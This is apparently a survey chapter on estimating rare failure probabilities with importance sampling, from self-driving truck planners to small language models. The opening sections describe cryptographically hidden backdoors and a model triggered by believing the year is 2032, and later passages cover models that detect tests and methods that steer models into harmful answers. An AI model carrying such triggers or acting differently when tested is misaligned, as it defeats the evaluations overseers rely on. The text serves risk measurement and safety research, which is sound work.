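Suppose a system fails only when its input contains a secret 64-bit string, chosen at random. There are 2⁶⁴ possible strings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The probabilities that any proposal gives to these strings add up to at most 1, so if the tester builds the proposal without knowing the secret, the correct string gets a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴ on average.

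For a ratio bound of *a* to hold, the proposal must give the trigger string a probability of at least 1/*a*. It can do this for at most *a* of the 2⁶⁴ strings. If *a* is a million, the chance that the trigger is one of them is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Learning from earlier tests hardly helps, because each passed test rules out only one string. After a billion tests, the chance of having found the trigger is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

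If nobody who uses the system knows the secret, this doesn't matter, because the failure probability in use is also about 2⁻⁶⁴. But someone who knows the secret can cause a failure at will. An estimate based on ordinary use would then be too low, because the actual deployment distribution would include that person's inputs.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is interested in tiny probabilities because they can rise sharply when the inputs change, as he points out in *Low probability estimation* (2025). His example is a model that tries to work out the current year from its inputs. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

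A tester might well guess the year but have difficulty producing an input that convinces the model of it. If the tester changes the dates on some newspaper articles, a capable model may notice that other details do not fit and conclude that it is being tested. Hilton adds a more extreme case from cryptography. A hash function turns an input into a string of bits. This is easy to calculate, but finding an input that produces a long string of zeros can be practically impossible. If such an input triggers the failure, even a tester who knows the rule cannot construct a failing case.

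*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use digital signatures to add a hidden trigger of this kind, called a backdoor, to any machine-learning model. An input activates the backdoor only if it carries a valid signature, and producing one requires a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who can only run the original and altered models will find an input on which their outputs differ.

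Hilton concludes that testers need methods that use a model's internals. In his example, they might find the branch that checks for 2032 and remove it without producing a convincing input. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would choose a distribution on which the trigger has some chance of firing, for instance by filling in the president's name and other uncertain details at random, and run an algorithm that calculates the estimate from the model's structure. This is easier than finding a failing input, because the algorithm only has to detect that one could exist.

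Suppose that the bad behaviour requires three neurons to fire together, and that each fires on one input in 1,000. In 100,000 random inputs, each neuron fires about 100 times, but there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any input activates all three. A tester who looks only at the output will almost certainly see no failures, but one who can see the neurons, and knows that they fire independently, can multiply the three rates to estimate a failure probability of one in a billion. This estimate can be far too low if the neurons tend to fire together, and the sample may not be enough to rule that out.

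Reading a model's internals is not guaranteed to work either. For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with the complete network and its training data. These backdoors are deliberate, and ordinary training may not produce anything so well hidden. But methods that read internals are at an early stage, and they were less accurate than importance sampling in Hilton's experiments on small language models.

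## Estimates over rare inputs in driving simulators and language models

Researchers need a reference value for the true failure probability to measure the error of an importance-sampling estimate. They can calculate it from a formula if the system is very simple. Otherwise they must run a huge number of tests without importance sampling, which is practical only if failures are not too rare or each test takes little compute. The best-checked results therefore come from toy problems and small models. In most of these studies, the cases, such as sensor noise or prompts, are random, but the same case always produces the same outcome.

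### Collisions in a commercial truck planner

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to test a complete self-driving system in simulation. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to concentrate simulated traffic on dangerous encounters. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied two related methods to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Earlier demonstrations of both methods had used much simpler driver models.

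In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's measurements of that vehicle's position. The distribution p is over sequences of position errors. Each error is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. The researchers treat these figures, which were not measured on a real sensor, as the largest errors a safety specification would allow, so a sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well.

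*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the error at each moment. The adversary gets a higher reward for errors that are more likely under p. It is penalized if the run ends without a collision, and penalized more if the truck never came close to one. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* runs the simulator on random errors, trains a diffusion model on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision, draws new errors from that model, and repeats.

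| | Plain sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs ending in a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors under p | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

In the same comparison, a standard driver model crashed in 40% of plain runs, so the commercial planner was far less prone to crashing. By the rule of three, the planner's 2,000 runs without a collision only show that its collision probability under p is probably below 0.15%.

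Despite the paper's title, neither method estimates that probability. Doing so would require weighting each collision by p/q̂, and the researchers report no weighted results. The table also suggests that adaptive stress testing would make a poor proposal. Its collisions were hundreds of orders of magnitude less probable under p than those from diffusion-based sampling, and Warner and colleagues report that these collisions tended to follow a single pattern. Like the delivery robot's proposal that neglects ice, adaptive stress testing produces a failure in almost every test but rarely produces the ones that matter most in use.

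The diffusion model found more varied and more likely collisions, but only nine in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five were mistakes by the planner. Those five may be more useful for finding faults to repair than hundreds of near-identical collisions.

### From a learned adversary to a probability

In the 2023 NASA paper *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino explain why adaptive stress testing doesn't give a valid failure probability by itself. The method reports the probability density of individual failing runs, which can be tiny even when many similar runs also fail. They therefore use the trained adversary to build a proposal distribution and weight the results.

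At each step, the simulator draws a disturbance from p and, with 95% probability, adds the adversary's choice to it, which gives a tilted distribution whose centre moves with the state of the system. The other 5% of steps use p alone, which limits the importance weight of one step to 20. Over ten steps, however, the limit is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, so it does little to prevent very large weights.

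One test of the method used a toy landing problem with a known answer. An aircraft starts slightly to one side of the runway's centre line and takes ten steps to reach the runway, with a random gust pushing it sideways at each step. It does not correct its course, and it fails if it lands too far from the line on either side. The exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would produce one failure in about 2.5 trillion runs. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a reported standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³.

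That standard error is almost certainly far too small. The procedure shifts the gusts but draws each starting position from p. The most likely way to fail combines a bad start with steady gusts in the same direction. With the paper's settings, a typical failing run starts more than five standard deviations off the line, and on average fewer than one of the 10 million runs would start that far out. The starting position alone gives the estimate a relative variance of about 100 million. The true standard error is therefore at least three times the failure probability, and about nine times the reported figure.

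Even with a relative variance of 100 million, the method would need about 25,000 times fewer runs than plain sampling. If the tester also tilted the starting position, with one tilt for each side of the runway, the relative variance would fall to about 8, and about 840 runs would give a 10% standard error.

Lipkis and Agogino found that partly trained adversaries consistently led to underestimates, so they advise monitoring the training. They also note that an adversary learns only the most likely failure from each starting point and misses any rarer ones. When the estimate may be too low, they suggest using the upper limit from plain sampling instead.

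They also warn that a small error in p, such as ignoring a correlation between one step and the next, can make a real failure impossible to discover. This applies to the truck tests, because the truck's noise model treats successive position errors as independent, while Warner and colleagues found that a collision required errors with a consistent leftward bias. Under independent noise, the chance that 50 errors in a row all fall to the left is about 1 in 10¹⁵, but a misaligned sensor may make it close to certain.

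### Upper bounds that allow for a bad proposal

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that holds even if the proposal misses failures, provided that the tester knows a weight bound B. They guarantee one with a defensive mixture. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results and μ̂ their average, then with probability at least 1 − β the failure probability is no higher than

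μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7B ln(2/β)/(3(n−1)).

The last term covers failures that have not yet appeared. Suppose the tester who knew only about gusts above 4 had taken half of 10,000 draws from p, so that B = 2. At 95% confidence, the last term alone would be 0.0017, above the true failure probability of 0.00138, so the bound would be valid even if the sample contained none of the neglected failures.

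However, the last term does not shrink as failures become rarer. When 85% of draws come from p, as in one of the paper's experiments, B is 1.18. The tester then needs about 10 million tests, even if none fails, to certify with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million. Plain sampling needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

Importance sampling improves precision when failures are common enough to measure. If the proposal distribution matches the failure region well, V is close to zero and the margin above the true value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling.

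Dietrich and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems for which a simplified model had supplied a set of supposedly safe starting states. The first was a car with adaptive cruise control. The simplified model assumed the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but in the test it braked at only 3. They took p to be uniform over the supposedly safe states. To build the proposal distribution, they trained a classifier to find the boundary of the failing states, drew a polygon around them, and mixed uniform draws from the polygon with draws from p. A reference run of 100 million plain tests gave a failure probability of 0.00845. As the number of tests grew, the weighted bound approached this value at close to the predicted 1/n rate.

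The second system was a quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its state had 12 dimensions, and p was a truncated normal distribution. The reference value, again from 100 million plain tests, was about 0.0137. With a million tests and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the standard bound from plain sampling was 0.0143. The improvement was small, partly because the learned region missed some failures and only 15% of the draws came from it. Both systems fail about once in a hundred cases, so these results do not show how the method performs on rare catastrophes.

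### Rare outputs of small language models

For language models, the case is a prompt, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a chosen token is the model's most likely next token, a problem simple enough that the estimates can be checked. The token stands in for a catastrophic output, though no output in this test is dangerous.

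"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions p, including random hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens and English words. Every prompt token is drawn independently. The reference probabilities come from running each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion. For each model and each p, the paper selects 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and it gives each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000. A token at the lower end of that range appears only about four times in the reference run, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

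The simpler importance sampler keeps the tokens independent and tilts the distribution at each position. It uses gradients to measure how much each possible token raises the target's score, averages this over many prompts, and increases the probability of the tokens that raise it most. It recalculates the gradients as the proposal changes. The weights are easy to compute because both p and q̂ are products over positions.

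This sampler draws each token independently, so it cannot represent interactions between tokens. Suppose the target's score is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Independent draws rarely match unless the sampler concentrates on a few tokens, and then it rarely produces the other matching pairs.

The second sampler tilts p by the target's score on the whole prompt:

q̂(x) ∝ p(x) exp(score(x)/T),

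where the temperature T controls the strength of the tilt. Since this distribution no longer splits into one factor per position, Wu and Hilton sample from it with a random walk. At each step, the walk picks a position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

They compared these samplers with two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. *Quadratic logit decomposition* runs the model on n ordinary prompts and splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. About 65,000 runs give about 4 billion combinations, which a sorting method counts without checking each one. The other, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution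 to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Importance sampling generally did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Hilton says in his talk that the two baselines, plain sampling and the fitted normal distribution, did worst. He also says that results varied widely between choices of p, some of which may be harder than others.

The scoring rule makes these results hard to translate into a saving in tests. For a true probability P and an estimate Q, the loss is

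P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a tester worried about missed risks. But many of the methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, replacing an estimate Q with aQᶜ + b and choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. (This a is unrelated to the ratio bound.) A method whose estimates were always 100 times too low would have a loss of zero after this adjustment, which would multiply them by 100. A tester who doesn't already know the true probabilities of similar outputs cannot make this correction.

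*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop poster by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, tries to speed up the random walk by adding a quick gradient-based check that discards unpromising replacements before the full model runs. On the one-layer model, this reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model from 2019, both the original method and the faster one gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because, with the same number of model calls, the walk rarely reaches prompts that produce the target. If so, cutting the running time by 16% would do little to help the walk reach those prompts on larger models.

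*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) keeps the same range of probabilities but works with final-layer activations instead of prompts. The rare event is then the region of this continuous space where the target token scores higher than every other token.

### Mistakes that cluster on a few inputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often language models get easy arithmetic problems wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They replaced the names, objects and numbers in nine word problems with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Their p makes all versions equally likely. A model answers each version several times and fails if the majority vote is wrong.

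The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures involved a single cup of water, which the model tried to convert into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal that favours such values, with a separate distribution for each blank. They move each distribution only a tenth of the way towards the weighted failures in each of ten rounds, so it still contains at least 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original uniform distribution at the end. They then mix in a defensive share of 10%, 30% or 50% from p.

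They measured the saving as the number of votes plain sampling needs divided by the number importance sampling needs for a confidence interval of the same width. With a defensive share of 10% and the largest number of answers per vote, the savings were:

| Model | Answers per vote | Problems | Smallest saving | Median saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 8 | 1.2 times | 6.1 times | 17 times |
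| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 24 | 5 | 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16 | 4 | none | 8.4 times | 156 times |

The paper's headline saving of 156 times is an outlier, since the median across all 17 combinations of model and problem is 4.6 times. It also depends heavily on the number of answers per vote. On the same problem, the saving was only 1.06 times with four answers and 2.75 times with eight. Random slips can decide a vote among four answers but are usually outvoted among 16, so the remaining errors are mainly on inputs that the model consistently gets wrong.

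The method aims for a proposal proportional to p times the failure probability of each case, which the paper describes as optimal. But Uesato and colleagues showed that when outcomes are still partly random, the best proposal is proportional to p times the square root of that probability. The method may therefore lose part of the potential saving, especially with few answers per vote.

The reference values came from a billion simulated votes, drawn from 16 to 40 stored answers per version. This let the researchers check 100 repeated estimates at every sample size, but the failure rates are for the stored answers and can differ from those for fresh ones. The researchers also tried many combinations of settings, kept those whose 99% intervals contained the reference value 98% to 100% of the time, and reported the best saving among them. A tester without a reference value could not choose settings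 this way.

Most of the measured failure rates were well above one in 100,000, the failure rate at five-nines reliability. On one problem, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed in 0.0254% of votes and Qwen in 0.0614%. The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to measure. The cross-entropy method here starts from p and has no graded score, so it can't improve its sampling distribution until ordinary draws produce a failure. With at most 100,000 draws per round, a one-in-a-million failure would appear about once across all ten rounds. Each problem has only about 100,000 versions, so a tester could instead run every version once.

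### Runaway answers in frontier models

A graded score lets a tester begin before seeing any real failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses one in RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's replies. The paper looks at two ways a model can waste computing power, by writing 20,000 tokens or more and by repeating itself almost endlessly. The score is the reply's length or a measure of its repetitiveness.

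Each prompt drawn from p starts as 200 independent normal random numbers. A fixed random map turns these into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents its tokens, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. Subset simulation works on the 200 numbers, so it needs no formula for the probability of a prompt. It uses 1,000 cases per stage, and each stage after the first takes 900 new runs of the model.

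They tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, failures were so common that 200 plain draws were enough. For the frontier models, RareTrap gave these estimates of overlong replies:

| Model and reasoning effort | Reply length counted as a failure | Estimated probability | Tests | Largest possible saving |
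|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 | 2.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 | 28 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 | 38 times |

The last column is calculated from the number of stages, assuming that all the cases within a stage are independent. They are actually dependent, so the real saving is smaller. If this dependence made the error five times as large, as in Helal and Elvira's funnel test, it would cancel nearly all the saving.

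The method also shows what the failures look like. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude but about 30% by the fourth stage. The frontier models used their default random sampling, so their probabilities reflect randomness in the replies as well as in the prompts.

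For four combinations of open-weight model and failure type, Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times and compared it with plain sampling. The average RareTrap estimate was inside the 95% interval from plain sampling for all four combinations. They did not check accuracy for much rarer failures and make no claim about it. They also warn that ties in the score can bias the estimated probability of a stage. Ties are likely when many replies stop at the same length limit.

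### Which prompts count as ordinary use

All these estimates depend on the choice of p. When RareTrap's testers changed the surrogate model, they changed the prompts and therefore the probability they were measuring. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an overlong reply was 54.5% with the model as its own surrogate and 0.93% with a small Qwen model. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 initial prompts with either surrogate. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but developers cannot use them to predict how often real users will see a runaway reply, because users rarely send strings of loosely related tokens. Eshra and colleagues call their distributions "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

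Sampling tokens independently has a similar drawback. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a blog post about Wu and Hilton's experiments, calls this choice "pretty restrictive" and predicts that later work will move beyond it. An audience member at Hilton's talk raised another objection, that if the worry is that the inputs will change, a probability under ordinary inputs may be little help in judging the risk after the change. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because it too requires the tester to think of plausible situations in which the model might misbehave.

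OpenAI has used a more realistic p. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) generate a new model's replies in simulated conversations before release and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they can compare these estimates with the rates observed in real use. The estimates were informative, and better than predictions based on conversations selected to provoke misbehaviour. Such conversations can show what goes wrong, but without weights they distort estimates of how often it happens.

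Realistic conversations also help evaluate models that behave differently when they detect a test. The rate at which models showed signs of suspecting a test was much closer to the real-use rate in the simulation than in traditional evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that conversations from public datasets also gave informative estimates, so outside researchers could run similar tests without OpenAI's private records.

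But this is still plain sampling, which loses resolution when failures are rare enough, as Eshra and colleagues point out. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, 100,000 simulated conversations have a 90% chance of containing no failure. A service that uses the model for 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 failures a day.

The method of Uesato and colleagues, which needs no formula for p, could in principle let such a test cover more conversations. A developer with 10 million recorded conversations could use a predictor to select the risky ones and run the new model on only a small fraction. The predictor would have to recognise the conversations in which the new model fails, and the records would have to contain such conversations. A kind of conversation that occurs once in a billion has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10 million.

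## Estimates of rare language-model outputs

Most of the language-model tests described so far drew prompts at random and measured how often the reply was bad. A model can also fail by chance on a single prompt, because at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and samples one. The same question may therefore get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once.

To estimate how often this happens, the tester keeps the prompt fixed and treats each complete output as a case x. Its probability p(x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A tester who can read these probabilities from the model knows p exactly. Because the prompt is fixed, the tester does not have to guess which prompts count as ordinary use, but the failure probability μ applies only to that prompt.

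### How the weights build up

When the proposal is also a language model, the importance weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token failing output 1.05 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the output is about 17,000 times rarer in testing than in use.

The perfect proposal can also be described token by token. Let g be the probability that the output will end in failure, given the tokens so far. The perfect proposal multiplies the original probability of each possible next token by

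g after the token / g before the token.

Multiplying these factors along a failing output cancels the intermediate values of g and leaves 1/μ, because g is μ before the first token and 1 at the end. If the failure has a probability of one in a million and the output is 200 tokens long, the average increase is only about 7% per token.

Nobody can calculate g for a realistic failure because, as Yang and colleagues point out, this would require summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Before the first token, g is also the number the tester wants to estimate.

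An approximate proposal raises some failing outputs more than others. Suppose that, among the failures it produces, the logarithm of the ratio at each token varies with a standard deviation of s, independently of the other tokens. Over L tokens the variance of the logarithm of the weight is then s²L. If this logarithm is roughly normal, uneven weights multiply the number of outputs needed by about e^(s²L):

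| Variation per token, s | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

A proposal that works well for short answers can therefore be useless for long ones.

### An altered model as the proposal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per question. They asked five chat models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model answered every question once by choosing the most likely token at each step, then 10,000 times by drawing tokens at random. Another language model, fine-tuned as a judge, classified the answers as harmful or not.

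| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never did anything harmful would still have at least one flagged answer on 63% of the questions. Olmo's 17.9% implies that the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers is at most about 1 in 50,000, assuming that false alarms are equally likely on every question. If the rate is no higher on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74.0% comes from answers that were actually harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable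 misaligned system could produce harmful answers that a judge does not recognise.

Their proposal is a version of the same model with altered internal activations, which make it less likely to refuse. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less closely. Two further settings bring the proposal closer to the original:

- Mixing: the proposal is a defensive mixture at every token, with a share α from the original model, so no single ratio exceeds 1/α.
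- Switching: after a set number of tokens, the original model writes the rest of the answer. Every later ratio is exactly 1, so only the opening tokens affect the weight.

With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, for example, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Mixing alone would allow weights of up to 2²⁰⁰ in a 200-token answer. Switching helps most when the first few words largely determine whether the model will refuse. Limiting the weights to 1,024 does not guarantee that the proposal covers the failures well.

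Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the share and the switching point with a form of the cross-entropy method. They generate answers to 10% of the questions under randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful answers, and select the combination whose proposal has the smallest estimated divergence from the true distribution of harmful answers. They use that combination for every question. The selected proposal had a lower error on every target model than the alternatives they tried.

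Weighted estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers per question generally agreed with plain estimates from 10,000, a 10- to 20-fold saving in samples. This saving doesn't account for the work of building and selecting the proposal. The researchers also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

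Plain sampling gives only rough reference values for the rarest answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 answers contains one on average, so the reference value has a standard error of 100%. The comparison also excluded questions for which the plain run produced no harmful answers. A question with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 therefore has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

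The test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report some much lower estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The harmful answer could be extremely rare, or samples from the proposal could have almost never included the more likely ways of giving it.

### Training a proposal

Activation steering needs examples of the behaviour, and the cross-entropy step needs some harmful answers to weight. Both may be unavailable for a one-in-a-billion failure. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the model to fail more often and can start without any examples of failure.

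Failure can be any yes-or-no property of the output. A separate signal guides the search, and training must be able to improve that signal gradually. In the main tests, an output counted as a failure if a particular rare token appeared anywhere in it. The signal was the log-probability that the copy gave this token, averaged over every step, whether or not the token appeared.

In each of 300 rounds, the method draws 128 outputs from the current copy and adjusts the copy to increase the average of

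S(x) − λR(x),

where S is the search signal and R is a penalty. At every token, the penalty measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy's next-token probabilities from the original's. The average of R over the copy's outputs is KL(q̂‖p), which is large when the copy concentrates on outputs that the original finds unlikely. After training, the copy stays fixed, and the tester draws fresh outputs from it for the weighted estimate.

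Without the penalty, the copy could learn one easy way of producing the token and neglect the rest. But even a perfect proposal has a penalty of ln(1/μ), which is 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion failure, so too large a λ keeps the copy from failing often. Yang and colleagues raise λ when a batch's effective sample size is below a target and lower λ when it is above. They treat effective sample size as only a rough guide to coverage.

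The penalty cannot restore a way of failing that the search signal leaves out. A signal that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow. If the failure is an AI agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, a signal that rewards every deletion command would waste some tests on attempts without permission, but it could still cover the full failure. A signal that rewards only one particular command could miss most of the risk. In a small test, the researchers trained a copy of the model to produce one token, then used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was lowest when the event matched the signal, and it grew when the event also allowed alternative tokens or required additional ones.

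### Measuring error in orders of magnitude

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They could check even the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, because single-token events can be estimated much better than by counting. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that the target token will come next, even if it draws a different one. Summing these probabilities through the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all. About a million ordinary runs gave a reference value for every token in the vocabulary, with a standard error of 0.74% for the rarest GPT-2 event at 50 tokens.

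At that precision, about 5,600 ordinary runs would give a 10% standard error for this event, so estimating it doesn't require importance sampling. The researchers didn't let the methods they tested use the shortcut because most failures have no equivalent.

They also avoided the usual measure of accuracy, the mean squared error divided by μ². An underestimate can add at most 1 to this measure, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81 and one a hundred times too high adds 9,801. The average can therefore depend on overestimates too rare to appear in a limited number of repetitions. A method that always reported almost zero would score about 1. For a one-in-a-billion event, plain sampling with 128 outputs would score about 7.8 million, so the useless method would seem millions of times better. In one of their tests, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement by this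 measure.

The error measure is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate/μ)| over repeated estimates, where μ is the true value. A score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of μ. Estimates ten times too high and ten times too low count equally, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The measure does not reflect how large the worst 5% of errors are.

For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this score averaged about 1.2 with 128 outputs per estimate after training. At that score, 95% of estimates for a typical event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ would lie between about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A tester could use such an estimate to tell whether a failure's probability is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but not whether a small change to the model had halved the risk.

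The next table shows how many outputs each method needs for a score of 1. The last column also counts the computing time for training. All the events are for GPT-2, and the first two rows are geometric averages over ten events each:

| Event | Probability | Plain outputs | Proposal outputs | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
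| One token within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in a set order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times slower) |

In the second row, the method takes about 37 minutes on one graphics processor, while plain sampling takes 24.5 days. For GPT-2 events in this range of probabilities, the average saving was above 800-fold at every length and accuracy level shown in the paper. Across all 80 single-token cases below 10⁻⁷, including those on Gemma-2, the median saving was 5,670-fold.

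The savings were smaller when the event could happen in more complicated ways. For example, if three tokens can appear in any order, the copy has to cover every order. The researchers also used a simple classifier to define profane outputs. Under the strictest definition, GPT-2 produced one with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. The trained copy needed only 64 outputs, compared with about 35,000 for plain sampling. But at the paper's timings, generating 35,000 outputs takes about 160 seconds, which is less than the 213 seconds reported for training a copy to produce a single token in outputs of the same length.

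Simpler proposals did worse. Those that could only add a fixed vector to the model's activations or output scores lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. The classical cross-entropy update hardly made rare tokens more common. In one test, where the target token had a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the resulting proposal produced it once in 64,000 outputs.

All these tests used search signals closely connected to the event. Such a signal is easy to write down when the tester knows the exact token, but a tester looking for deception or sabotage would have no equally reliable signal.

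### Rewriting outputs with a Markov chain

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) avoids token-level weights by using a method from statistical physics. The method starts with a complete output, then repeatedly cuts it at a random point, uses the original model to generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to how the change affects a score φ.

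Over many steps, the chain samples from a tilted distribution proportional to

p(x) e^(−λφ(x)).

A negative λ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. Dorman and colleagues run chains with increasingly strong tilts and combine them with ordinary samples. In each weight, p(x) cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the weight depends only on the score and on one normalising constant for each tilt, which they estimate from the samples. The basic method therefore needs the model's outputs but not its token probabilities.

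They applied it to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, which wrote 100-token continuations of one opening sentence. One score measured how difficult the text was to read. The chains generated about as many tokens as 4 million plain continuations, but reached scores with estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those the plain continuations reached. Many of the hardest texts consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave these texts a surprisingly high probability, although nothing like them would appear in a human story.

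The drawback of avoiding token weights is that successive outputs are similar, as in subset simulation, and a chain may take a long time to reach a new kind of output. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, but they had no independent values to check them against.

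Yang and colleagues tested the method on five single-token events with known probabilities. They gave it 1.38 times the computing time of their own method, including training:

| Reference probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
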